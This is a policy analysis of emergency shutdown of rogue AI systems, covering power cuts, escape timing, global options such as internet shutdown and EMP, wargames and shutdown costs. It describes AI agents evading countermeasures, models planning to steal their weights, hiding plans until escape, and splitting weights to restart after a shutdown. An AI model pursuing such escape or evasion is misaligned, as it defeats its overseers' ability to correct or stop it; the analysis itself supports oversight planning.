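The legal problem goes beyond the limits of Section 202(c). Utilities can often cut off a customer without notice if a fire or dangerous wiring makes the supply unsafe, but a building running a rogue system might have neither hazard. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that electricity law doesn't anticipate the need to cut power to a facility at once because its computing is harming people thousands of miles away. A utility that acted without clear authority could expect lawsuits from every tenant in the building.

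Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is through the courts if the companies involved won't act voluntarily. Heatmap points out that the agent might copy itself elsewhere before a court order took effect, so Colgan and colleagues call cutting the grid supply a weak backstop at best.

Their conclusion is persuasive for the case they have in mind, a moderately dangerous system running on machines that officials can identify. They accept that people might quickly disregard legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency. A utility might also agree to an urgent government request and leave the legal questions for later. But it would be unwise to rely on that, because a system could do serious damage while still looking like an ordinary criminal case, and the utility's managers would then have good reason to ask for a court order first.

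Colgan and colleagues also argue that current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. The AI Kill Switch Act fits this description on electricity, because it gives no instructions to the utility, the building's owner, or the diesel supplier.

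## When would cutting the power stop a rogue system?

Cutting the power stops a rogue system only if its computers go dark before it can run somewhere else. Somebody has to notice that something is wrong, find the building where the system runs, decide to cut the supply, and open the breaker. Then the backup power has to run out, unless somebody shuts it off. The power cut is in time if

*t*<sub>detect</sub> + *t*<sub>locate</sub> + *t*<sub>decide</sub> + *t*<sub>disconnect</sub> + *t*<sub>backup</sub> < *t*<sub>escape</sub>

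Both times start when the system begins acting outside its operator's control. The escape time is how long the system then needs to get a copy of its weights running on machines that the power cut won't reach.

People can sometimes respond faster than this sum suggests, because some steps can overlap. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people can act on a warning before they understand the problem, and that automatic limits can act without them. But even a power cut that comes in time doesn't undo what the system has already done.

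### Three cases

The hours in this table are invented, to show how the condition works.

| | Training run at one site | Commercial agent on leased servers | Copies in several countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 6 | 24 | 24 |
| Locate | 0 | 48 | 120 |
| Decide | 2 | 72 | 72 |
| Disconnect | 1 | 4 | 24 |
| Exhaust backup power | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| **Total** | **57** | **196** | **288** |
| **Time the system needs to run elsewhere** | **72** | **12** | **0** |

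The training run is the case best suited to a power cut, because everybody knows where the model is and no customers depend on it yet. The cut works with 15 hours to spare, and it would take only about nine hours if the owner hadn't bought generators. But the operator could normally stop the run with a command in minutes, so cutting the power would matter only if the operator refused or had lost control of its own software.

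The 72 hours depend heavily on the site's security. Sending a trillion-weight model over a one-gigabit connection takes a little over two hours, so the system would spend most of its time reaching the weights, getting past the site's defences and obtaining servers. If the site limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second, sending the model alone would take more than nine days.

The commercial agent resembles the example from Colgan and colleagues. It runs on two rented servers and can rent more with stolen credentials. The power cut comes more than a week too late. Even if everyone acted instantly, the backup power would last four times as long as the agent needs to escape.

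The company that rents out the servers could do much better. Suppose it notices strange traffic within four hours, identifies the customer from its own records in one hour, and takes another hour to decide. It could switch off the two servers after about six hours, half the time the agent needs, and leave every other machine in the building running.

Once a rogue system has escaped and has copies in several countries, officials would have to stop every copy before any could replace the others. If they had a 90% chance of stopping each copy in time, independently of the rest, their chance of stopping all of them would be 59% with five copies and only 12% with 20. A single remaining copy that doubled every 12 hours would become 1,024 copies in five days, if it could find enough machines.

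A system built on an open model starts out close to this case, because other people's machines already hold its weights. It only has to move its instructions, records and credentials, which are small files.

Researchers test whether models can obtain computing power and start copies of themselves, but success in a controlled test doesn't show how long a real escape would take.

The events of July 2026 suggest that detection could take much longer than the table assumes. After OpenAI's agents regained internet access, the company took twelve days to connect them to the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had been trying to copy their model to other machines, twelve days would have been enough in all three cases, however quickly a utility could cut the power.

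### What makes a system hard to unplug

Officials at the British Foreign Office once asked Oliver Sourbut whether people could just unplug an AI system that became too dangerous. In *Can't we just unplug it?*, he lists six properties that make this harder:

- rapidity, when a system gains power faster than people can react;
- imperceptibility, when people don't notice how powerful it has become, or that it is doing harm;
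- robustness, when it has no single point of failure, so people have to find and stop many parts;
- dependence, when other valuable things would stop with it;
- defence, when it can protect itself with weapons, hacking, propaganda or the law;
- expansionism, when it copies itself or keeps growing.

A system with enough of any one of these traits can be very hard to stop. Rapidity and expansionism let it escape sooner, and the others mostly slow people's response.

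Developers have commercial reasons to build in some of these properties. Customers want a fast, always available service, so engineers spread it over many machines and plan for somebody cutting the power to some of them. Axios explains that the strongest AI systems have no single plug to pull, although President Trump has said that people will have "a little gear" for stopping a robot they don't like.

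When some people depend on an AI system, it is unclear who "we" are in the question of whether we can unplug it. A firm that runs its warehouse with the system may oppose a shutdown that its neighbours want. Sourbut expects early resistance to come perhaps as much from emotional attachment and concern for the system's welfare as from economic need. He therefore sees large risks in letting people think of AI systems as friends or partners.

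An organisation can also lose the practical ability to switch a system off while keeping the legal right. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how this can happen as people lose the knowledge and resources to do the work themselves. They recommend keeping human expertise and independent fallback systems, and testing the changeover before anyone needs it.

OpenAI's agents were imperceptible, robust and expansionist to some degree, but they ran on a research model in a test, so no customers depended on it. That probably helped OpenAI lock the model's weights within three days of identifying the cause. A company would find it harder to lock a model that ran its customers' payrolls.

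### Would the owner want to?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) doubt that an AI company would cut the power even if it could. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that it is hard to get companies to shut off a source of revenue. They say that companies have observed models planning to steal their own weights and have found reasons to dismiss each incident, such as that the model was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was contrived.

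The companies behaved better than this in 2026, when Anthropic withdrew two models, and OpenAI shut down its research model and paused some training.

But neither company gave up much of its current income. Anthropic acted under a government order and kept its other models available, and OpenAI had never sold the research model. Nobody yet knows what a company would do if its main product showed signs of escaping and no government had ordered it to act.

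The claim about dismissed warnings has held up better, as OpenAI's response to the alert of 27 June shows.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think that a system smarter than people would hide its plans until it was too late to respond. By the time its operators noticed, it might be running in a hostile state's data centre, or as smaller copies on stolen computers. It could finish its preparations while everything it did still looked innocent, then escape within minutes, too quickly for anyone to cut the power in time.

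This argument seems right about a system that could reliably deceive its operators for weeks. People disagree about whether anybody will build one, and even a very intelligent system would have limits. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater reject the idea that a superintelligence would be nearly omnipotent, because computation, information theory and physics would still limit it. A cap on outgoing traffic is a modest example. Intelligence doesn't make a cable carry more data, although a clever system might find another cable or make a smaller version of itself.

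Gruetzemacher builds on this idea. He wants people to keep a physical way to quickly shut down all large power plants and grids, and he wants it designed so that nobody could bypass it by hacking alone. Restarting them would require more than one person to physically prove their identity. He also wants robots to stop working unless human-controlled infrastructure regularly renews their permission.

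### Accidents and adversaries

The right way to stop a system also depends on how people lost control of it. Gruetzemacher separates accidental from adversarial loss of control. In an accidental case, AI systems might compete for electricity or money faster than people can intervene, without any of them trying to escape oversight. Or people might come to rely on AI so heavily that they can't agree to switch it off. In an adversarial case, a system intentionally works against human control.

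He recommends circuit breakers for fast-moving accidents. They act automatically when a measurement crosses a preset limit and are quick to reset. Stock exchanges halt trading this way when prices fall sharply, and nuclear reactors have emergency shutdown systems. A breaker should leave the system disconnected if it fails or somebody tampers with it.

An adversary can adapt to a fixed mechanism, so Gruetzemacher wants people to escalate deliberately, with each step requiring more senior approval. They would keep each measure in place until they verified that the threat was gone.

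He sorts both kinds of response into three classes.

| Class | Effect on infrastructure | Against an accident | Against an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one facility | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, human approval of decisions | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system, AI countermeasures |
| 1 | Substantial restrictions | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks, emergency limits on compute | Network shutdowns, denial of compute, coordinated international action |
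| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting of cross-border links | Shutdown of power and production |

"Cutting the power" can therefore mean disconnecting one data centre, which is a class 0 measure, or shutting down a country's electricity, which is class 2. Gruetzemacher thinks class 2 measures would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water, and he would use them only if humanity were about to be disempowered. His general rule is to use a class of response only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the response would cause. That is sensible, but officials would have to estimate both amounts within hours, possibly before they knew what the system could do.

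In his framework, disconnecting one site is most useful during a "self-exfiltration window", a short period in which a very capable system has begun to operate independently but still depends on machines that people can identify. People still have a chance to act before the system escapes. If the system is weak and confined, they can usually stop it by milder means. Once it has many copies or is deeply embedded in infrastructure, the window has closed.

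The framework is less helpful for telling an accident from an attack, as Gruetzemacher acknowledges. The behavior of OpenAI's agents seemed to be a bit of both. The agents had no known plan to undermine human control, and their cooperation grew out of the test they were trying to pass. But they also got around the measures OpenAI took against them, as an adversary would.

OpenAI first responded by pausing testing briefly, and the agents were back on the internet a day after testing resumed.

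### Removing the system before the power returns

A power cut leaves the weights on disk, along with any program set to run at startup. If staff restore the power before removing the system, it may start running again. Gruetzemacher therefore treats removal, which he calls threat neutralisation, as a separate step that must come before anyone relaxes the emergency measures.

An adversarial system might prepare for a power shutdown. Gruetzemacher imagines one that splits its weights among many people's home devices and leaves behind a small program that follows the news. When the news suggests the emergency is ending, the program restarts the system. The system would run very slowly across so many devices, but it would have learned from its failed attempt.

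He suggests that data centres restart in a safe mode that lets staff examine the machines before normal work resumes. If officials cut the power but left the network connected, they could disconnect the network before turning the power back on. The surest method would be to leave the equipment off for good and replace it. He doubts that anybody would do this on a large scale unless the damage had come close to threatening humanity's existence.

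Cutting the power is much more realistic for a few racks of servers than for a whole data centre. Hugging Face did something similar in July when it rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. In a whole data centre, staff would also have to check stored backups, because restoring an infected one could bring the rogue system back.

If officials cut the site's network connections before the power, the system couldn't use them to send its weights elsewhere while the generators ran, so the 48 hours of backup power in the table would matter much less. The weakness, which Colgan and colleagues identify, is that officials would have to find every connection. But closing even the fastest ones would give them more time.

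### Could anyone stop a system that had spread worldwide?

Once copies are running in many countries, disconnecting individual sites may not be enough. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three more drastic measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice against a system that threatened catastrophe. He leaves out power cuts to data centres because they are local.

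The most destructive option is an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear warheads exploded in space, which would induce high voltages in wires and electronics on the ground. One explosion would produce a strong field over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover.

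Nobody knows how well this would work. A windowless building with metal walls would weaken the field tenfold, and large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. The pulse might do more damage to the electricity grid than to the chips. That would cause a vast power cut, but data centres with working generators could keep running while homes lost power. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer says that if officials knew where the targets were, they might prefer to cut power to a cluster of data centres or a region.

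A global internet shutdown would aim to stop the system spreading and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- The largest network companies could stop announcing the routes that tell traffic where to go. This would make nearly the whole internet unreachable, but most of these companies are probably outside the United States.
- The organisations that run the root servers, the top level of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, could switch them off. Nine of the 12 are American and the others are in allied countries, so this may be the more practical method. But stored copies of the records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly.
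- People could physically disconnect the buildings where networks meet and the cables under the sea. There are more than 1,000 such buildings and, including those still planned, more than 600 cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain.

None of these methods would remove the system from the machines it was already using. People would have to do that afterwards, without the internet to help them organise it. Banks, emergency services and the controls of power and water systems would also lose connections they rely on.

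The remaining option is to fight AI with AI. Programs that Vermeer calls "digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power that the rogue system needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would search for the rogue system and delete it. The hunter/killer AI's owners could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue system would have to steal computing power.

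An AI tool able to beat the rogue system might need just as much freedom, and people might lose control of it too. Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but he calls them highly speculative. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper, would use them mainly to remove a system that people had already contained. That seems the better use, because people would have more time to test the tool and either program would have fewer places to spread.

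Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to offer a reliable answer to a rogue AI that has spread around the world. He recommends more research. He also recommends that countries plan together before a crisis, so that they can combine local, regional and national measures instead of relying on one government's drastic act. Above all, he wants to prevent the situation from arising. His analysis is preliminary and doesn't cover every option, but the difficulties he identifies are serious enough that nobody should count on being able to shut down such an AI worldwide.

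### What officials asked for in a simulated crisis

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND ran over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In each two-hour session, participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and advised the president. Vermeer co-wrote the report.

The crisis began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, participants learned that the attackers were autonomous AI agents, which were spreading around the world, taking over factories, and not communicating with anyone.

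Participants first wanted to know who was behind the attack. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for further aggression, perhaps against Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI system, they wanted China's help to lock down networks and stop it spreading. They thought it would be very hard to do both. In a real crisis, uncertainty about the attacker could therefore delay a decision by days.

They looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles.

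Participants also asked for a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug. They mostly meant systems that the agents might attack, such as water and power controls, which they wanted to take offline before the agents reached them. So a real emergency might involve disconnecting a lot of equipment that wasn't running the AI. Participants preferred targeted shutdowns to switching everything off, but doubted that the government could carry them out. Targeted shutdowns would require help from the companies that made and used the equipment, some of them foreign, and some participants thought each machine would need a physical switch in case its software was compromised.

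Their ideas for counterattacking the agents ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, but they didn't know which would work. They also wanted a private channel to China, backup systems for essential services, and, in one exercise, a way to communicate that the agents couldn't intercept or disrupt.

These results are suggestive, but they come from a small and mixed group. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the four sessions, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. Many participants thought an effective response to a rogue AI system might be nearly impossible, but in the scenario the agents had already spread across the world, which made that conclusion likely.

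The players' readiness to isolate suspect data centres before knowing who was responsible is more useful for planning, because it would let officials act during the week that the players spent without an answer. But someone would still have to identify the data centres to isolate. According to Smith and colleagues, participants said the United States had not built the ability to find compromised systems, track them and shut them down.

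## What would an emergency shutdown cost?

Nobody has deliberately cut the power to an AI system, so nobody has measured what it would cost. The closest evidence comes from the withdrawal of Anthropic's two models in June 2026 and from accidents that stopped computers, cloud services or a country's electricity. The cost depends mostly on how much else stops along with the AI.

| What stops | Who is hurt first | How soon | What returns with the service |
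|---|---|---|---|
| One model | People and firms whose software uses it | At once | Nearly everything, though the model may behave differently |
| One data centre | Every tenant in the building | As soon as the machines stop | Data on intact disks, but not unsaved work |
| One cloud region | Thousands of companies and their customers | Within minutes | Most services within a day or so, once backlogs clear |
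| National power or internet | Everybody, starting with people who rely on medical equipment | Minutes to hours | Much of the postponed spending, but not spoiled food, lost production or lives |

### One model

Users of Fable 5 had almost no time to prepare. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours early on 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model, and that users had lost access by about 10 pm that day. They could still use Anthropic's less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8 (Fortune, 2026). Customers who had upgraded since Fable's release three days earlier could cancel for a partial refund, according to Happy Mag's *A Four-Day Fable*.

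Evidence of what users lost is mostly anecdotal. The publisher O'Reilly describes what happened to Gene Kim, who writes books about keeping computer systems running. He had built a personal archive run by a group of AI agents, with about 50,000 lines of code. When Fable became unavailable in the middle of a session, his agents switched to Opus 4.8 and continued working, but poorly. One agent kept signing its log entries as Fable all day. A change that nobody had approved went into the main code marked "ratified", while a dashboard showed that everything was fine. Kim shut down the scheduled jobs he could find, but he missed one, which ran at three in the morning.

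He recovered within hours, using instructions that Fable had drafted but never filed. We can't generalize from one man's hobby project, and few businesses could have depended on a model that had been public for three days. But the case shows that a weaker replacement can make mistakes nobody notices, so some of the harm may be discovered after the original model returns.

Ordinary outages provide better numbers. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a register of 5,868 AI service failures at 30 providers in 2025 and 2026, and compared them with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Some Ethereum users run programs that profit from price differences between exchanges, and the blockchain records when each program is published and when it trades. On the day of an eight-hour AI outage, the number of operators publishing new trading programs fell by about a third. It was similarly low two days later,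 then rebounded on the third day. Programs already in use traded as usual.

So the outages seem to have delayed work without destroying much of it. Trading programs are a favourable case, though, because they have to act within milliseconds and so can't rely on a language model that takes several seconds to answer. A call centre that uses a model to talk to customers would stop at once. The outages in the comparison also lasted no more than 24 hours, so we can't infer much from them about a withdrawal as long as Fable's, which lasted 19 days.

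Italy banned ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023. *Beyond Code* (2025) found that the ban cut software developers' output by 6.4%. An earlier study, which covered a shorter period, found no significant overall effect and some improvement among less experienced developers. Developers rely on AI far more now, so the same ban would probably reduce their output more.

A developer's lost revenue is easier to calculate. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The unaudited figure projects recent sales over a whole year, and works out to about $178 million a day across all of Anthropic's products. Withdrawing one model would cost the company less, because many customers would switch to another of its models.

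The developer's lost revenue understates the cost to society, because people usually buy something only if it is worth more to them than its price. Suppose a firm pays $200 a month for a model that saves it $1,000 worth of work. Each day without the model costs the developer about $7 and the firm about $33 of work, less any refund. The firm's customers may also have to wait. But some of the developer's lost revenue goes to its competitors, so that part isn't a loss to society.

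### One data centre

A data centre that only trains AI is fairly cheap to stop, and the training run can resume from its last saved copy. Suppose a 100-megawatt site delivers 80 megawatts to its computers, all of which are the eight-chip servers described earlier, drawing 14.3 kilowatts each. The site then has about 45,000 chips. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, keeping them idle costs about $3.2 million a day.

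Shutting down a data centre that hosts other people's systems is very different. On 26 September 2025, a battery fire broke out at the South Korean government's data centre in Daejeon. The fire directly hit 96 systems, and staff switched off another 551 to protect them from the heat. The government later raised its count of systems out of service to 709. People lost access to services including post office banking and digital identity cards. Two weeks after the fire, fewer than a third of the systems were working again.

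Most of that outage was therefore a precautionary shutdown, which makes it an unusually close comparison. It also shows how slow a restart can be, although staff had to deal with burnt equipment and damaged power supplies, which a planned stop wouldn't cause.

The worst loss in the Daejeon fire was a shared drive holding 858 terabytes of civil servants' files, which were permanently lost because the drive was so large that it had no outside backup. An orderly shutdown would leave the disks intact, but some files could be damaged if the batteries ran out while programs were still writing data. Investigators might also keep the disks as evidence.

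### One cloud region

A cloud region is a group of data centres that a provider runs as one service. Amazon's oldest and busiest region, in northern Virginia, failed on 20 October 2025 when an automated system emptied the internet address record of an important database service. Engineers restored the record in less than three hours, but the region needed about 12 more hours to recover fully because its other systems had fallen behind and couldn't catch up immediately.

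The disruption spread to banks, games, messaging apps and government websites, some of them in Europe. Parametrix, which insures against cloud failures, estimated that American companies lost $500 million to $650 million. Such estimates are rough. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, put insured losses between $38 million and $581 million.

Turning off a whole region would probably cost more per hour than Amazon's October failure did. Most of Amazon's servers kept running then, and many customers had only partial trouble. A deliberate shutdown would stop every server in the region, including those running the programs that customers use to move their work elsewhere. Advance warning could reduce the losses, but the rogue system might also detect it.

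Recovering from a computer outage can be expensive even after its cause has been removed. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at $500 million. Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion at the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

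Stopping a hosted AI model wouldn't crash its customers' computers, so the comparison exaggerates the cost of a typical AI shutdown. It would be more accurate if companies had built one model into check-in desks, hospital records and payment systems, and those systems couldn't start without it.

### National power or internet

The blackout of 28 April 2025 cut power to mainland Spain and Portugal. *One year on* (Court, 2026) reports that full restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, and that transport and telecommunications failed in the meantime. News reports linked at least seven deaths in Spain to the blackout, from causes such as generator fumes.

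Estimates of the cost to Spain vary eightfold. CaixaBank Research's *The economic impact of the blackout in detail* used the bank's card and cash data to estimate that household spending fell by 34% on the day of the blackout. People made up more than half of that over the next two days, leaving a net fall of 15%. The bank put the loss at under €400 million of GDP, assuming that investment, exports and the rest of the economy were unaffected. Factories stopped, so that assumption must be partly wrong.

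Catalan News' *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m* (2025) reports the Spanish government's preliminary upper limit for losses from the 2025 blackout, half from consumer spending and half from industrial production. Powell's *Spain, Portugal count toll from mass blackout* (2025) reports an estimate by Spain's main business lobby of €1.6 billion, or 0.1% of annual GDP. The economy ministry later settled on about €200 million, which The European Conservative's *Spain's Government Downplays Blackout's True Economic Impact* disputes using companies' earnings reports. The outlet is partisan and business lobbies have reason to stress losses, but a government has just as much reason to play them down.

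A day-long blackout in the United States would cost roughly $6 billion to $30 billion if the loss were the same share of annual GDP as in the bank's and the lobby's estimates, 0.02% to 0.1%. A longer one would cost much more per day, as food spoiled, water pumps stopped and hospitals ran short of fuel. In February 2021 more than four million homes and businesses in Texas lost power, many of them for several days. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that the storm and blackout cost the state $80 billion to $130 billion, and officials counted 246 deaths. Some of this harm came from the cold rather than the blackout. A shutdown meant to defeat a rogue system might well also last for days, because staff would have to remove the system before restoring power.

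Gonzales, Ito and Reguant, economists who study a 2025 blackout in Chile, say the economic effects of such large blackouts remain largely unknown. Even less is known about the effects of cutting off a rich country's internet. In a 2016 report for Facebook, Deloitte estimated that a highly connected country would lose $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people, or about $800 million a day for the United States. That estimate must be far too low today, since American companies lost nearly that much when a single Amazon region partly failed.

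A national blackout is also a poor way to stop AI. In Spain, homes lost power immediately, while data centres with generators could keep running. But CaixaBank Research found that online spending fell even in parts of Spain that still had electricity, probably because some mainland servers were down. A blackout can therefore hurt people far outside the area it covers without stopping AI.

### When is a shutdown worth it?

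A shutdown is worth its cost if

*p* × *s* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the alarm is real, *s* is the chance that the shutdown works, *H* is the harm it would avert, and *C* is what the shutdown costs. The cost comes in full whether or not the alarm is real.

Suppose an agent in a shared data centre seems to be breaking into banks. Officials think there is a 20% chance that the alarm is real and a 60% chance that closing the building would stop the agent. Stopping it would prevent $2 billion of harm, and closing the building would cost $100 million. The expected benefit is 0.2 × 0.6 × $2 billion, or $240 million, so they should close it. Each of the other rows in this table changes one assumption for the worse.

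| Case | Alarm is real | Shutdown works | Expected benefit | Cost | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 60% | $240 million | $100 million | Yes |
| More false alarms | 7.4% | 60% | $89 million | $100 million | No |
| Delay | 20% | 20% | $80 million | $100 million | No |
| Growing dependence | 20% | 60% | $240 million | $400 million | No |

A fairly accurate monitor can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a company runs its agents a million times a year and ten of those runs are dangerous. Its monitor catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the harmless runs. That makes eight real alarms and about 100 false ones, so only 8 in 108, or 7.4%, are real.

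A second check can help a lot. If it cleared 90 of the 100 false alarms and none of the real ones, 8 of the remaining 18 would be real, or 44%. Closing the building would then have an expected benefit of $533 million. But the agent may use the time the check takes to escape. In this example the check is worthwhile unless it cuts the chance of a successful shutdown from 60% to below about 11%, so officials could accept quite a long delay unless the agent needed only minutes to copy itself elsewhere.

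People could also disagree about what counts as a real alarm. Fable's safeguards could in fact be bypassed in June, but Anthropic argued that withdrawing models over faults like this would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. The formula depends on the probability of serious harm, which can be small even when the reported fault is real.

Dependence on AI can increase both sides of the inequality, so its effect is harder to judge than the table suggests. As hospitals and banks rely more on AI, shutting it down costs more, but a rogue system inside those organisations could also do more damage. The case for a shutdown weakens over time only if its cost grows faster than the harm it could prevent. That seems likely when a widely used model goes wrong in one place, since shutting it down would take it away from every user.

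Officials can also be misled if they apply the formula to only one option. Suppose revoking the agent's credentials would cost $1 million and have a 50% chance of working. Closing the building would raise that chance by ten percentage points, which is worth $40 million here, but it would cost $99 million more. Officials should revoke the credentials first and close the building only if that fails, provided they would still have time to close it.

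### Where the rule breaks down

Now suppose the possible harm is $100 trillion, a little less than the world economy produces in a year. With the same 60% chance of success, closing the $100 million data centre would be worth it if the alarm had a 1 in 600,000 chance of being real. A national blackout costing $30 billion would be worth it at 1 in 2,000, so officials who followed the formula would black out the country even if they were 99.95% sure the alarm was false.

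Nobody can estimate such probabilities well. An expert may be able to tell a 10% risk from a 50% risk, but can hardly tell a risk of 1 in 600,000 from one of 1 in 60 million, and the decision depends entirely on that difference. If the harm is human extinction, there is also no agreed figure to multiply the probability by. Anyone who treats extinction as infinitely bad has to accept a shutdown at any cost, however weak the evidence.

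The costs could also be extreme. A long national blackout could kill many people and leave a government less able to deal with a real emergency. Perez notes that even an escalator's stop button can injure riders when someone presses it for no reason.

Gruetzemacher would reserve the most drastic measures for cases in which officials have "extremely high-confidence verification" and approval from the highest political level. He also thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for these measures, because a false alarm would do so much damage. These restrictions fill a gap in his general rule that the threatened damage should roughly match the damage from the response. If the two are equal, a shutdown prevents as much damage as it causes, on average, only when the alarm is certain to be real and the shutdown is certain to work. But he concedes that officials may be unlikely to get high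 confidence quickly.

A reasonable compromise is to act on weak evidence when the measure does little harm and is easy to reverse, and to demand specific evidence before doing anything that could kill people. Officials could agree on that evidence in advance, for example that investigators have found the system running on machines it had taken over. They would sometimes wait too long as a result, but without such a requirement, they could justify cutting the power by imagining a large enough catastrophe.

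### Making a shutdown cheaper

Separating AI from other computing would probably reduce the damage most. If AI chips had their own buildings, or at least their own circuits and network connections, an operator could shut them down without cutting off a hospital's records. This would first require knowing where the chips are. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe inspectors who would count the AI chips in each data centre and install cameras to make sure they stayed there. They say this could start immediately, given access to the sites. The inspections are meant to check compliance with treaties, but an emergency team could also use the records to identify which machines to leave running.

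Separation doesn't help a hospital whose staff need the AI itself, and it may raise costs for companies that now fill idle servers with other work. Scher and Thiergart also warn that developers could spread a training run over many smaller sites, so tracking only the largest sites may not be enough.

Organisations that use AI need a fallback, such as another company's model, older software or people who still know how to do the work. After losing Fable, Kim tried a competing product from OpenAI and found that his instructions transferred with almost no effort. Not every business could switch so easily, and if everyone chose the same substitute, its provider might not have enough chips.

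Some people keep part of AI's benefit after losing access to it, even without a substitute. Wu cites research on customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months and kept up their faster pace when it went down, apparently because they had learned from it. Workers who let a model do the whole job are less likely to learn this way.

Kim's experience shows that fallbacks need to be tested in advance. When he heard that Fable would be withdrawn in ten days, he planned to give Opus 4.8 only his code and written instructions and see whether it could run the system. The order came about a day into the plan. The test would probably have shown that Opus gave up when an outdated help page said a command didn't exist, whereas Fable checked the code and ran the command anyway. A company could run the same test one afternoon a month by switching off its main model and counting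 the failures.

A staged restart makes users wait longer but reduces the risk of a second emergency. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes one such restart, in which selected government organisations got Mythos 5 back before the public got Fable 5. Fable 5 returned first on Anthropic's own services and soon afterwards on those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It came back with more restrictions, so the disruption continued for some users, who complained that it now refused basic biology questions and handed routine coding to the weaker model.

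The most useful preparations for the largest shutdowns would protect basic supplies. Gruetzemacher wants countries to secure food and medicine and to add spare capacity to their power systems. He thinks food is the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe. These preparations would also help after an earthquake or a cyberattack, so they would be useful even if no AI system ever had to be shut down.

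He argues that such measures reduce the risk from AI indirectly, because officials who know that a shutdown will cause manageable harm are more likely to order one when it is needed. He adds that a credible threat of shutdown might deter an AI system from trying to take control, but this is much more speculative, and he accepts that a system expecting its developers to replace it soon might take the risk anyway.

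The argument about officials is sound, but readiness to act could lead to many needless closures. In the example with 108 alarms a year, closing the building each time would cost $10.8 billion and avert $9.6 billion of harm, so it isn't worth doing. If preparation halved the cost of each closure to $50 million, the total would fall to $5.4 billion, and the policy would be worthwhile. But 100 of the closures each year would be responses to false alarms, and the tenants would probably leave long before the year was over.

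## Could a shutdown work across borders?

A government can shut down AI only where it can enforce the order. American officials could close a data centre in Indiana, but a copy of the same model in China or Bulgaria would keep running and could go on attacking American networks. A country that switched off its own AI would also lose tools it might need to defend itself, and would worry about rivals getting ahead.

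A country could act alone against machines everywhere, for example by trying to shut down the global internet, but such measures are drastic and unlikely to be reliable. It could instead agree with other countries that they will all switch off their machines, have an off switch built into chips before they are sold, or threaten to sabotage a rival's machines.

All three are better suited to halting dangerous AI development than to catching a rogue system that has escaped. Governments might have months to arrange a halt, but an escaped system might start new copies within hours.

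### What a coordinated halt would need

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list what governments would need to jointly halt AI development. All three work at MIRI, the institute of Yudkowsky and Soares. They want governments to be able to restrict training new models, continuing to train finished ones, and running them. If nobody has trained a dangerous model yet, limits on training might be enough. Once one exists, governments also have to control the machines that can run it, which far outnumber the machines that can train one.

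They rate how ready the technology is for each measure. "High" means no technological obstacle exists, "medium" means real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" means not even a working prototype exists.

| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments through makers and distributors | High |
| Inspecting data centres regularly | High |
| Closing chip factories in a way other countries can check | High |
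| Restricting the publication of dangerous models' weights | High |
| Moving AI chips into a few registered data centres | Medium |
| Protecting weights from theft | Medium |
| Controlling or locating chips through features built into them | Low |
| Monitoring or restricting personal computers | Low |

The ratings are preliminary and don't account for politics. For example, tracking the whereabouts of leading AI researchers is also rated "high", although few democracies would find it easy. But judging by the table, governments could start with inspectors and shipping records, without waiting for new chips.

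Barnett and colleagues also describe two plans of their own. In one, the "Last-minute Wake-up", world leaders do little until AI has caused substantial harm. They deal with the emergency, then set up worldwide monitoring of AI chips, which might include switching the chips off or allowing only approved work.

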